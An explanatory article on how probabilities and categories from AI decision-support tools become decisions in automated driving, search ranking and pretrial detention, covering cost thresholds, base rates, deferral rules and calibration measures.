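# Categories and Probabilities from AI Tools in the Decisions of Cars, Search Engines and Judges

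## What do these tools put out, and what is left to decide?

An AI decision-support tool produces output that other software or a person uses to make a decision. The output may be a category such as "bicycle" or "spam", a number, a ranked list or a few sentences of text. A car's planning software chooses speed and path using categories and probabilities from the models that process the car's sensor data. A search engine's rules use scores to rank and filter web pages. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial may see the label "high risk" in the file. These outputs don't settle how hard to brake, which page to put first, or whether to detain the defendant.

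Most tools of this kind do one narrow job, but since September 2026 several companies have sold general-purpose ones. TypeSafe AI, which the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida co-founded, released a model called Jev. A developer supplies some information and a question, and Jev returns a choice from a fixed list, a rating or the probability of a "yes", rather than prose (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive judgement. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* states that the developer, not Jev, is responsible for decisions based on the answers.

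### One shape, five forms of output

Suppose a car is driving at night and its camera records a tall, blurred shape at the edge of the headlight beam. The car's model has four categories for it: bicycle, pedestrian, debris and vehicle. The numbers below are illustrative.

The model's last computation gives each category a raw score, such as 2.0 for bicycle, 1.6 for pedestrian, 1.0 for debris and 0 for vehicle. The scores rank the categories and show that bicycle and pedestrian are close. But they have no unit, so a planner cannot weigh 1.6 against the drawbacks of braking. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability either. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text against the company's usage policies, returns a yes/no flag and a number from 0 to 1 for each kind of violation. According to the description in a forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, these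 numbers "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

A standard conversion, the softmax function, turns raw scores into a probability for each class. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The shape then has a 46% chance of being a bicycle, 31% a pedestrian, 17% debris and 6% a vehicle. The planning software can weigh the 31% chance of a pedestrian against the drawbacks of slowing down, provided that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 31 in 100 shapes given a 31% chance of being a pedestrian are pedestrians.

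The four probabilities add up to 100% even if the shape on the road is a deer and the only options are bicycle, pedestrian, debris and vehicle. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026), on a family of Chinese language models that answer with probabilities, points out that these probabilities hold only for the options offered. In *SO-Arena*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether System One models can detect that the right option is missing. They showed each question with and without the correct option, and measured how often a model gave "no correct option here" a higher probability when the correct option was missing. They combined this with a test of whether answers stay the same when the options are reordered. The System One model with the best overall performance came only seventh on the combined measure, so accuracy on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a model handles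 a missing option. OpenAI advises developers to include a fallback option such as "other".

A single label, such as "bicycle", is the easiest output to act on because a programmer can write one rule per category. But here the label leaves out that the shape is probably not a bicycle, and it would be the same if the probability of a bicycle were 99%. Some tools therefore add a confidence figure. In an example from the Italian article *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains that a shop charged an order twice. OpenAI's Decisions API, a rival to Jev, assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence index of 0.93. Yan and Guo's models return a similar index, which they warn is not the probability of being correct. It measures how lopsided the distribution is. To calculate it, they multiply the largest probability by the number of options,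 subtract 1, and divide the result by the number of options minus 1. The result for the shape on the road is 0.28. With three departments and a largest probability of 0.95, the formula gives 0.925, which rounds to OpenAI's 0.93, so OpenAI may be using the same formula.

A prediction set is a list of possible labels built to contain the true one with a stated frequency. At 90%, the set for the shape might be bicycle, pedestrian and debris. The set doesn't show how likely each label is. Someone who has calibrated probabilities and knows how bad each possible mistake would be can work out the best action, but the best way to use a set is underdefined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), the method's main drawback is the practical difficulty that a set can hold several labels or none,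 while acting usually requires one option.

A recommendation names an action, for instance "slow to 30 km/h". To produce one, somebody has to add information that none of the other forms contains, namely how bad it would be to hit a pedestrian and how bad it would be to brake for a plastic bag. A person who receives only the recommendation can see neither the probabilities nor these judgements. A recommendation to lend, for example, doesn't always mean that default is unlikely. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a credit system that may lend to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. Researchers can also test the effect of recommendations separately from that of information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, compared no AI support, a display that only synthesised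 information, and a display that also recommended what to do.

### Rankings, ratings and written answers

A ranking orders cases against one another. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) uses the word for ordered classes that have no outside standard, so the best of ten poor web pages still comes first. The order also depends on what the designer chose to sort by. If customer A has a 10% chance of spending $500 and customer B has a 40% chance of spending $50, sorting by probability puts B first, but sorting by expected revenue puts A first, with $50 to B's $20.

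When a model rates something on an ordered scale, a single figure can hide how its probabilities are split. Suppose the scale for damage to a parcel is none (0), slight (1) or severe (2), and the model gives 50% to none and 50% to severe. Yan and Guo report the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, which here is 1, or "slight", the one level with a probability of zero. Li and colleagues instead take the most probable level, but here none and severe tie.

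Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generate a written answer piece by piece. For the shape on the road, the answer might be, "There appears to be a cyclist ahead, though visibility is poor." Such an answer can include reasons and qualifications that a label cannot. But "appears" does not correspond to a particular number. The interface for generated text does not expose probabilities, as Yan and Guo note, so a program that depends on the uncertainty has to recover them. Search engines now place such answers above their links, and readers have to judge from the wording alone how far to trust them.

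### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

When software or a person turns a probability into a yes or a no, they can make two kinds of error. They can flag a case they shouldn't have (a false positive) or fail to flag one they should have (a false negative). The number of each depends on the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing in question is true.

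Suppose that 20 of 1,000 uncertain shapes on night roads are people on foot or on bicycles, a base rate of 2%. The software flags a shape as a person whenever the probability that it is one exceeds a threshold. With this threshold, the software flags 90% of the people and 5% of everything else.

| | Person | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 931 | 933 |
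| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flags, 49 (73%) are wrong. The tool wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless shapes, but there are 49 times as many harmless shapes as people, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The tool classifies 949 of the 1,000 shapes correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly and miss every person on the road.

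The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues apply it to an AI tool's suggestion in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. The numerator is the tool's recall (the share of true cases that it flags) times the base rate. The denominator is that same product plus the false positive rate times the share of cases that are not true. The figures above give 0.018 divided by 0.067, or 27%. On a street outside a theatre at closing time, where perhaps 300 of 1,000 shapes are people, the same tool would produce 270 correct flags and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. The trustworthiness of a flag therefore has to be worked out for each place where the tool is used.

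People often leave out the base rate, and Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. One is to treat "person" and "something else" as equally likely beforehand, which in this example would put the chance that a flag is right at 95% instead of 27%. The other is to mistake the recall for that chance, which gives 90%. They hypothesize that much over-reliance, the following of outputs that are wrong, comes from this mistake, because users take the system's general reliability for the chance that the flag at hand is correct. They also propose an interface that asks users for their own estimate first and then computes the combined probability.

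Many of a tool's flags can be false even when the base rate is well above 2%. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained a neural network to screen photographs of skin for cancer and used 15 of its cases in an experiment. The network was right about two of the three cancers and ten of the twelve benign moles, or 80% overall, but two of its four cancer flags were false. (The paper gives the base rate as 25%, but three in fifteen is 20%.) A false flag leads to a doctor's visit, while a missed cancer can be fatal, so the number of errors alone doesn't settle which tool is better.

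### Who or what acts on the output

The same output can be used in different ways. Sometimes software acts on it without anyone reviewing the individual case. A spam filter works like this, and so does a program that Tom's Hardware sketches, in which a company asks Jev, "Is the customer requesting a refund?" and the code moves on to the next step if the confidence is above, say, 85%. A person still chose the 85% threshold, which applies to every later case.

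In other cases, a person sees the output and then decides. When someone applies for a loan, an algorithm may compute a credit score and pass it to a bank employee, who grants or refuses the loan. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* calls the score a "recommendation" once it reaches the employee, even though it names no action, and notes that liability generally attaches to the employee's final decision. The employee may see more than the score. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, distinguishes the prediction from information about that prediction, such as its uncertainty, and from information about the model or its training data. Having a person decide can also take more time. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* cites a field study in a radiology department where AI tools slowed doctors down because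 their recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' own judgement.

In other systems, software acts while a person watches and stands ready to intervene, as a driver does in a partly automated car. People are bad at this kind of watching. Researchers first recognised over-reliance in aviation in the late 1980s, and Mikhaylova and colleagues recount that an early explanation was complacency, a self-satisfied lapse of vigilance in operators who monitor automatic controls. To work out how much attention would be enough, researchers borrowed the signal-processing theorem that one must sample a signal more than twice as often as its fastest component repeats. A driver who glances at the road every five seconds, for example, can miss a hazard that develops in two.

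The same tool can be used in more than one arrangement. In the billing example, the shop's software can route a message automatically when the probability is above a threshold and pass it to an employee otherwise.

### Cars, search engines and courts

In a car with automated driving, planning software acts on the output many times a second, and depending on the system, a driver may be responsible for taking over. Some forms of output take too long to be usable here. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that OpenAI's service, which is meant for business software, cut response times in some tasks from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 42 metres in 1–3 seconds and at most 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds. Serious errors tend to be apparent at once, as a collision or a sudden stop, and sensor logs can show afterwards which label or probability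 preceded them. A near miss may leave no trace outside those logs. Passengers bear the consequences of errors, as do pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never chose to use the system.

A search engine's rules rank and filter pages in a fraction of a second, without a person looking at the individual query. The searcher then decides which result to open and what to believe, and can take as long as they like. Errors are hard to notice. Searchers don't know which pages were left out, and a false statement in a written answer comes to light only if somebody checks it. The owner of a page that a spam filter wrongly removed may notice a fall in visitors without learning the cause. Bad information harms the searcher, and the loss of readers harms the publisher.

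In court, a judge has minutes or days to decide, and considers the tool's output along with the charges, the record and the lawyers' arguments. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The court finds out when a released defendant fails to appear, but it has no way to learn that a detained defendant would have come back. Mikhaylova and colleagues count assessments of reoffending among the judgements whose correctness is unknown or can be checked only in the long run, over a series of similar cases. A false positive means days or months of detention for the defendant, and a false negative may result in harm to a victim.

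## How does a probability become a decision?

Whether to act depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how probable each outcome is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general method for combining the two. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The best option is the one with the lowest expected cost. Elkan counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money.

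When the only options are to act or not to act, the method comes down to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the thing in question is true, for instance that somebody is standing in the road. Acting is a mistake if it is untrue, which has a probability of 1 − p, and this mistake costs C_FP (the cost of a false positive). Not acting is a mistake if it is true, which has a probability of p, and this mistake costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative). If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

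- the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP
- the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN

Acting is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

**Act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both doesn't change it. The rule also assumes p is calibrated.

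The idea is much older than machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes its cost model from a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the value of weather warnings. In this model, protecting against a storm costs C whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without protection costs L, so protection is worthwhile when the probability of a storm, p, exceeds C/L. This is the same rule, because needless protection wastes C and failing to protect costs L − C more than protecting would have. The two add up to L, so C/L is the cost of needless protection divided by the sum of the two error costs.

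### One probability, three decisions

Suppose a tool gives each of these events a probability of 0.3: a person is in the road, a web page is spam, and a defendant will be arrested again if released. The costs below are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold | Expected cost at 0.3: acting / not acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 (needless braking) | 1,000 (collision) | about 0.001 | 0.7 / 300 | Brake |
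| Hide the page | 4 (good page hidden) | 1 (spam shown) | 0.8 | 2.8 / 0.3 | Show it |
| Detain | 10 (wrongful detention) | 1 (wrongful release) | about 0.91 | 7 / 0.3 | Release |

The same number leads the car to brake and the court to release. Someone who considered wrongful release ten times worse than wrongful detention would have a threshold of about 0.09 and would detain this defendant. (A real car chooses among several degrees of braking and steering, which calls for Elkan's general method.)

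Costs can also differ from case to case within one setting. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing an honest one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase when the probability of fraud is above 23%, but it should refuse a $5,000 purchase when the probability is above 2.3%, even if that purchase is very probably honest.

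Correct decisions may have costs too. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before a patient has an operation. It measures cost as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Intervening lowers the cost by 95 − 15 = 80 for a patient with cancer and raises it by 5 for a patient without, so the threshold for intervening is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. In general, C_FP in the rule becomes the extra cost of acting when the claim is false, and C_FN becomes the extra cost of not acting when it is true.

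Wynants and colleagues also found that a threshold of 31% produced the fewest errors in their data. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% increases the share of cancers the model misses from 2% to 12%, but reduces the share of benign tumours it flags from 39% to 15%. If missing a cancer is as much worse than needless surgery as they assume, the 6% threshold is better.

The 31% threshold also points to a problem with the probabilities. Minimising the number of errors means treating both kinds of error as equally bad, and the rule then puts the threshold at 50%. With perfectly calibrated probabilities and enough patients, no other threshold would produce fewer errors. But the published figures imply that about six in ten of the tumours with a stated risk between 31% and 50% were malignant, so the stated risks in this range were too low.

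### The cost judgement inside a label

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a probability into a label, and that choice implies how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, even if nobody considered this when choosing. If the threshold is t, the ratio of C_FN to C_FP is (1 − t) / t. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* applies this calculation to a suggested threshold of 7.5% risk for prescribing statins, which implies that misclassifying someone who will develop heart disease is about 12 times as bad as misclassifying someone who won't. The refund program that Tom's Hardware sketched proceeds when the confidence is above 85%. If that figure is a probability, the threshold implies that proceeding wrongly is 5.7 times as bad as wrongly holding back.

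A tool that always gives the more probable of two labels has a threshold of 50% and so treats both errors as equally bad. A developer who chooses between tools by their accuracy does the same. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They object that in criminal sentencing, accuracy "equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release", contrary to most legal and ethical frameworks.

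Someone who weighs the errors differently from the supplier of a label can't apply their own threshold if they receive only the label. Suppose a supplier labels pages "spam" when the probability exceeds 50%, and a search engine buys these labels. The engine weighs the errors as in the table, so its threshold is 80%. Of 100 pages labelled spam, 60 had a probability of 60% and 40 had a probability of 95%. The engine should show the first 60 and hide the other 40, but it can't tell them apart because they all have the same label.

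- If it hides all 100, it hides 26 good pages, at a cost of 104.
- If it shows all 100, it shows 74 spam pages, at a cost of 74.
- With the probabilities, it would show 36 spam pages and hide 2 good ones, at a cost of 44.

Even if the engine uses the fact that 74% of pages with this label are spam, the best it can do is show them all. No calculation on the labels alone can reduce the loss to 44, because the labels omit the information that separated the two groups.

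### Should a tool pass on probabilities?

The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a tool should usually report a probability rather than a category. He calls classification a premature decision because the tool, instead of the person who will act, decides how much each kind of error matters. For example, he wants to weigh the slight nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the chance of rain himself, and a forecast of "it will rain today" doesn't let him do that. A probability also shows how likely the resulting decision is to be wrong. If a doctor doesn't treat a patient whose probability of disease is 0.1, the chance that this is a mistake is 0.1. If the importance of each error later changes, the same probability can still be used, whereas a category has to be assigned again.

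Harrell accepts labels for tasks such as recognising printed letters, where there is one right answer and almost every case is clear. The blurred shape on the night road falls in between, because it has one right answer but the image doesn't reveal it.

One argument for labels is that they are faster to use. Wynants and colleagues generally favour probabilities, but accept that emergency medicine leaves little time for deliberation and that risk groups tied to a recommended treatment make decisions easier there. This advantage applies to people, but software can compare a number with a threshold about as quickly as it can read a label, so speed gives a car's planner no reason to discard the probabilities.

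Another argument for a shared threshold is consistency. If each official chose their own, some people with a probability of 0.6 would be detained and others released on the same evidence. A shared threshold of 0.6 prevents this, but it separates people at 0.59 and 0.61 while treating those at 0.61 and 0.99 alike. Institutions don't always agree on a threshold either. Wynants and colleagues report that American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and that a later guideline from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force raised it.

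Labels can also help with accountability. Outsiders can work out the cost ratio implied by a published threshold and dispute it, whereas an official who receives a probability and then decides may never state a ratio. Many people also handle probabilities badly. A user who makes the base-rate mistakes that Mikhaylova and colleagues describe, for example, may decide worse with a number than with a well-chosen label.

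These replies are good reasons to have a stated rule for action, and sometimes to put a label on the screen, but weaker reasons to discard the probability. A tool can show both the label and the probability. Wynants and colleagues suggest that doctors tell patients their own risk and compare it with the threshold in the guideline. A patient with a 7% risk and one with a 60% risk then know that their positions are very different, even if the guideline recommends the same treatment for both.

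Some decisions need neither a label nor a cost threshold. In an example like Harrell's, a marketer who can afford to advertise to 500 people picks the 500 most likely to buy. Flores and colleagues treat such quotas, along with the allocation of intensive care beds, as a separate kind of problem. The cost rule applies to each case separately, but with ten beds, admitting one patient means turning away another, so the effective threshold depends on who else is waiting.

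### Referring a case onward

Besides acting or not acting, a decision-maker can often defer the decision. A spam filter can send a page to a human reviewer, and a doctor can order another test. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when to defer.

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs 0 and a referral costs c. If the tool gives the most probable label, whose probability is p_max, it will be wrong with a probability of 1 − p_max, so that is also its expected cost. Referring the case is at least as good when c is no larger than this:

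**Refer when p_max ≤ 1 − c; otherwise give the most probable label.**

For the shape on the road, p_max was 0.46 (bicycle), so by this rule the software should refer the case unless c, the penalty for a referral, is more than 0.54. With only two possible labels, p_max is never below 0.5, so referring can be worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. If c is 0.2, the tool should refer every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

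The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. If a referral costs r, it beats not acting when p × C_FN is greater than r, and it beats acting when (1 − p) × C_FP is greater than r. The case should therefore be referred when p lies between r / C_FN and 1 − r / C_FP. In the search engine example, C_FP is 4 and C_FN is 1. If having a person check a page costs 0.2, pages between 0.2 and 0.95 should go to the reviewer. The engine was right to show the page at 0.3 when it had only two options, but that page should now go to the reviewer too, because showing it has an expected cost of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for a check. If a check cost 0.8 or more, no page would be worth checking.

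The cost of a referral has to include the reviewer's time, the reviewer's mistakes and the harm done by waiting. This cost may vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. Handing control to a driver does little harm on an empty road with ten seconds to spare. Two seconds before a collision, it may do more harm than any decision the software could make, and under the rule the software then decides for itself.

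*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Because neural networks can produce unreliable probabilities, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, avoid estimating probabilities at all. If c is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether p is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between, so it is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train the tool to make these comparisons directly.

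This is the strongest technical argument against Harrell, because estimating more than the decision needs can make the decision worse. But it holds only while the costs stay fixed. If a reviewer's time becomes more expensive, c changes, and the developer has to retrain the tool for the new thresholds, whereas someone with good probabilities would only have to change two numbers.

### When people disagree about the costs

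The rule assumes we know how harmful each kind of error is, but for many decisions nobody has measured this and people disagree about it. In a detention decision, needless detention harms the defendant, while a mistaken release may harm a victim. Even in medicine, where both errors harm the same patient, Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to weigh them differently.

Asking people for a range of thresholds partly solves this problem. Suppose that everyone involved considers wrongful detention at least as bad as wrongful release, and at most ten times as bad. Their thresholds for detention then run from 0.5 to 0.91. They would all release a defendant at 0.3 and detain one at 0.95, and could disagree only about defendants between 0.5 and 0.91. For a tumour, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many needless operations a person would accept to find one cancer. An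 answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or 6%, and a more cautious person's answer might lower it to 1%. For developers testing a tool, Flores and colleagues propose a measure that averages the harm from the tool's errors over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, instead of assuming one.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His maxim is about how many errors of each kind to accept, not how bad each error is, so it doesn't give the court a cost ratio of 10 to 1 or the resulting threshold of 0.91. Courts with the same threshold can make the two kinds of error in very different proportions. Suppose two courts both detain people whose probability of being arrested again is above 0.91. Each has 100 defendants with a probability of 0.95, and so detains 5 people needlessly. The other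 900 defendants have a probability of 0.1 in one court and 0.01 in the other, so the first court wrongly releases 90 people and the second 9. That is 18 wrongful releases for each wrongful detention in the first court and fewer than 2 in the second.

Both courts use the same threshold, so it cannot guarantee any particular ratio of errors. The law article *Burden of Proof* calls similar maxims in medicine, such as one that ranks ten healthy patients with side effects against one untreated patient, "confused, indeed absurd". A doctor should consider how much the treatment helps those who need it and how much it harms those who don't.

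### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The probability that a patient is ill may not show how much treatment would help. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. But a perfect forecast would not help someone decide whether to pay for a rain dance, because they need to know whether rain dances cause rain.

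They express this in an equation. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, such as rain. The change in payoff from a change in the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this value depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires evidence about causes. This effect is the only thing that matters for a rain dance, but it is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains.

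Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but 43.5% of those in the top 1% of predicted risk did. (The article's text gives 56%, which doesn't fit its other numbers.) The researchers left out deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with risk. They needed both steps to treat the decision as an umbrella problem.

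Even here, someone has to weigh the harm against the benefit. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also make 38,533 people wait who would have survived.

Kleinberg and colleagues also count pretrial detention as a prediction problem, since it depends on what the defendant would do if released. This fits the choice between jail and release fairly well, because a person in jail mostly cannot commit crimes outside it. It fits milder measures less well, such as driving a defendant to court. Suppose a missed hearing costs $100 and a lift costs $5. Defendant A is hiding from the police, and a lift reduces his chance of missing court from 30% to 28%. Defendant B has no car, and a lift reduces her chance from 15% to 3%. On average, the lift saves $2 for A, which is less than it costs,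 and $12 for B. But a court that offered lifts to the defendants with the highest risk would pick A.

In such cases, acting is worthwhile when (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than C, where p₀ is the probability of the bad outcome without the action and p₁ is the probability with it. Ångström's rule is the special case in which the action removes the danger completely, so p₁ is zero. Most tools learn from past records, so they estimate the probability under whatever people did at the time, which may be neither p₀ nor p₁.

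An accurate tool can therefore do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model scores better than before on a test of how well it separates them.

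If a hospital gives extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks than the model predicted, so the model's measured accuracy falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed patients' outcomes.

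## When can a stated probability be believed?

The cost rule leads to good decisions only if its probabilities are right, and nobody can check a probability from a single case. If a tool gives a 30% chance that a shape on the road is a person, that estimate is compatible with the shape being a person or something else. Only a large number of cases can show that a tool's probabilities are too high or too low.

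### Calibration and resolution

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Let P̂ be the tool's output, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | P̂ = p) = p, for every value of p.

For predictions with more than two labels, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full calibration, the stricter requirement, in which the probabilities of all the labels match the frequencies, from top-class calibration, in which only the largest probability has to. Many studies measure only top-class calibration. That is not enough for a car's planner, which also uses smaller probabilities, such as the 31% chance that the blurred shape was a pedestrian.

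A calibrated tool can still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Tool A gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day. Tool B gives 0.1 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half, and it rains on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both tools are calibrated, but only B separates wetter days from drier ones, a property called resolution.

Resolution makes the probabilities useful. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4, so it makes sense to carry one when the probability of rain is above 0.2. Over 1,000 days, someone with tool A always carries an umbrella, and 700 of those days are dry, for a total loss of 700. Someone with tool B carries one on 500 days, 250 of them dry, and gets wet on 50 of the other days, for a total loss of 250 + 200 = 450.

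### Measuring the error

The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. It is the average squared difference between the probability p_i and the outcome y_i over n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a tool that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Tool A's expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Tool B's expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 on the drier days and 0.25 on the wetter ones, for an average of 0.17.

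To see where the difference comes from, suppose that the outcome occurs in a share q of the cases to which a tool gives p. The expected score for these cases is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the calibration error. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Berta and colleagues call the second term the refinement error. It shrinks as the tool sorts cases into groups where the outcome almost always or almost never occurs. Both tools have a calibration error of zero, so their scores consist entirely of refinement error. Tool B improves on always giving the base rate by 0.04, which is its resolution.

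A reliability diagram shows only calibration. To draw one, an analyst sorts the cases into bins by their stated probability, then plots the share of true cases in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin:

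ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share true in bin b − average probability in bin b|

A recent experiment shows how these measures can give different results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, the model had solved 9 of the remaining 87.

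| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The first row contributes 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048), or 0.23, to the ECE, and the total is 0.513. The Brier score is 0.351, worse than giving 0.5 every time. But the probabilities were fairly good for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 0.75 and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these numbers to choose which problem to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve. With only nine successes, even the ranking is uncertain.

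A useless tool can have an ECE of zero, as Tool A does. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a tool gives 0.42 to cases that come true 48% of the time, and 0.48 to an equal number that come true 42% of the time, a bin from 0.4 to 0.5 shows no error. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins. For such reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on language models that grade other models' answers, mainly uses the Brier score and a similar measure, log loss.

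### Why a network's output need not be a probability

The softmax function does not ensure that a neural network's probabilities match how often each label is right. For instance, doubling the raw scores for the shape on the road leaves the labels in the same order but raises the probability of a bicycle from 46% to 62%. Which probability is closer to how often the label is right depends on how large the network's raw scores became during training.

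Training usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With unlimited data, this would favour the true probabilities. But a large network can learn to label nearly every training example correctly, after which it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. This confidence is justified on the training examples, but the network remains just as confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

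Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared a small, older network called LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on a standard collection of images in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, against 0.049 for LeNet, because its confidence was far above its accuracy. Calibration also got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, though they did not claim to have proved that these changes cause overconfidence. In one training run, the share of test images the network labelled wrongly fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images, measured by log loss, got worse.

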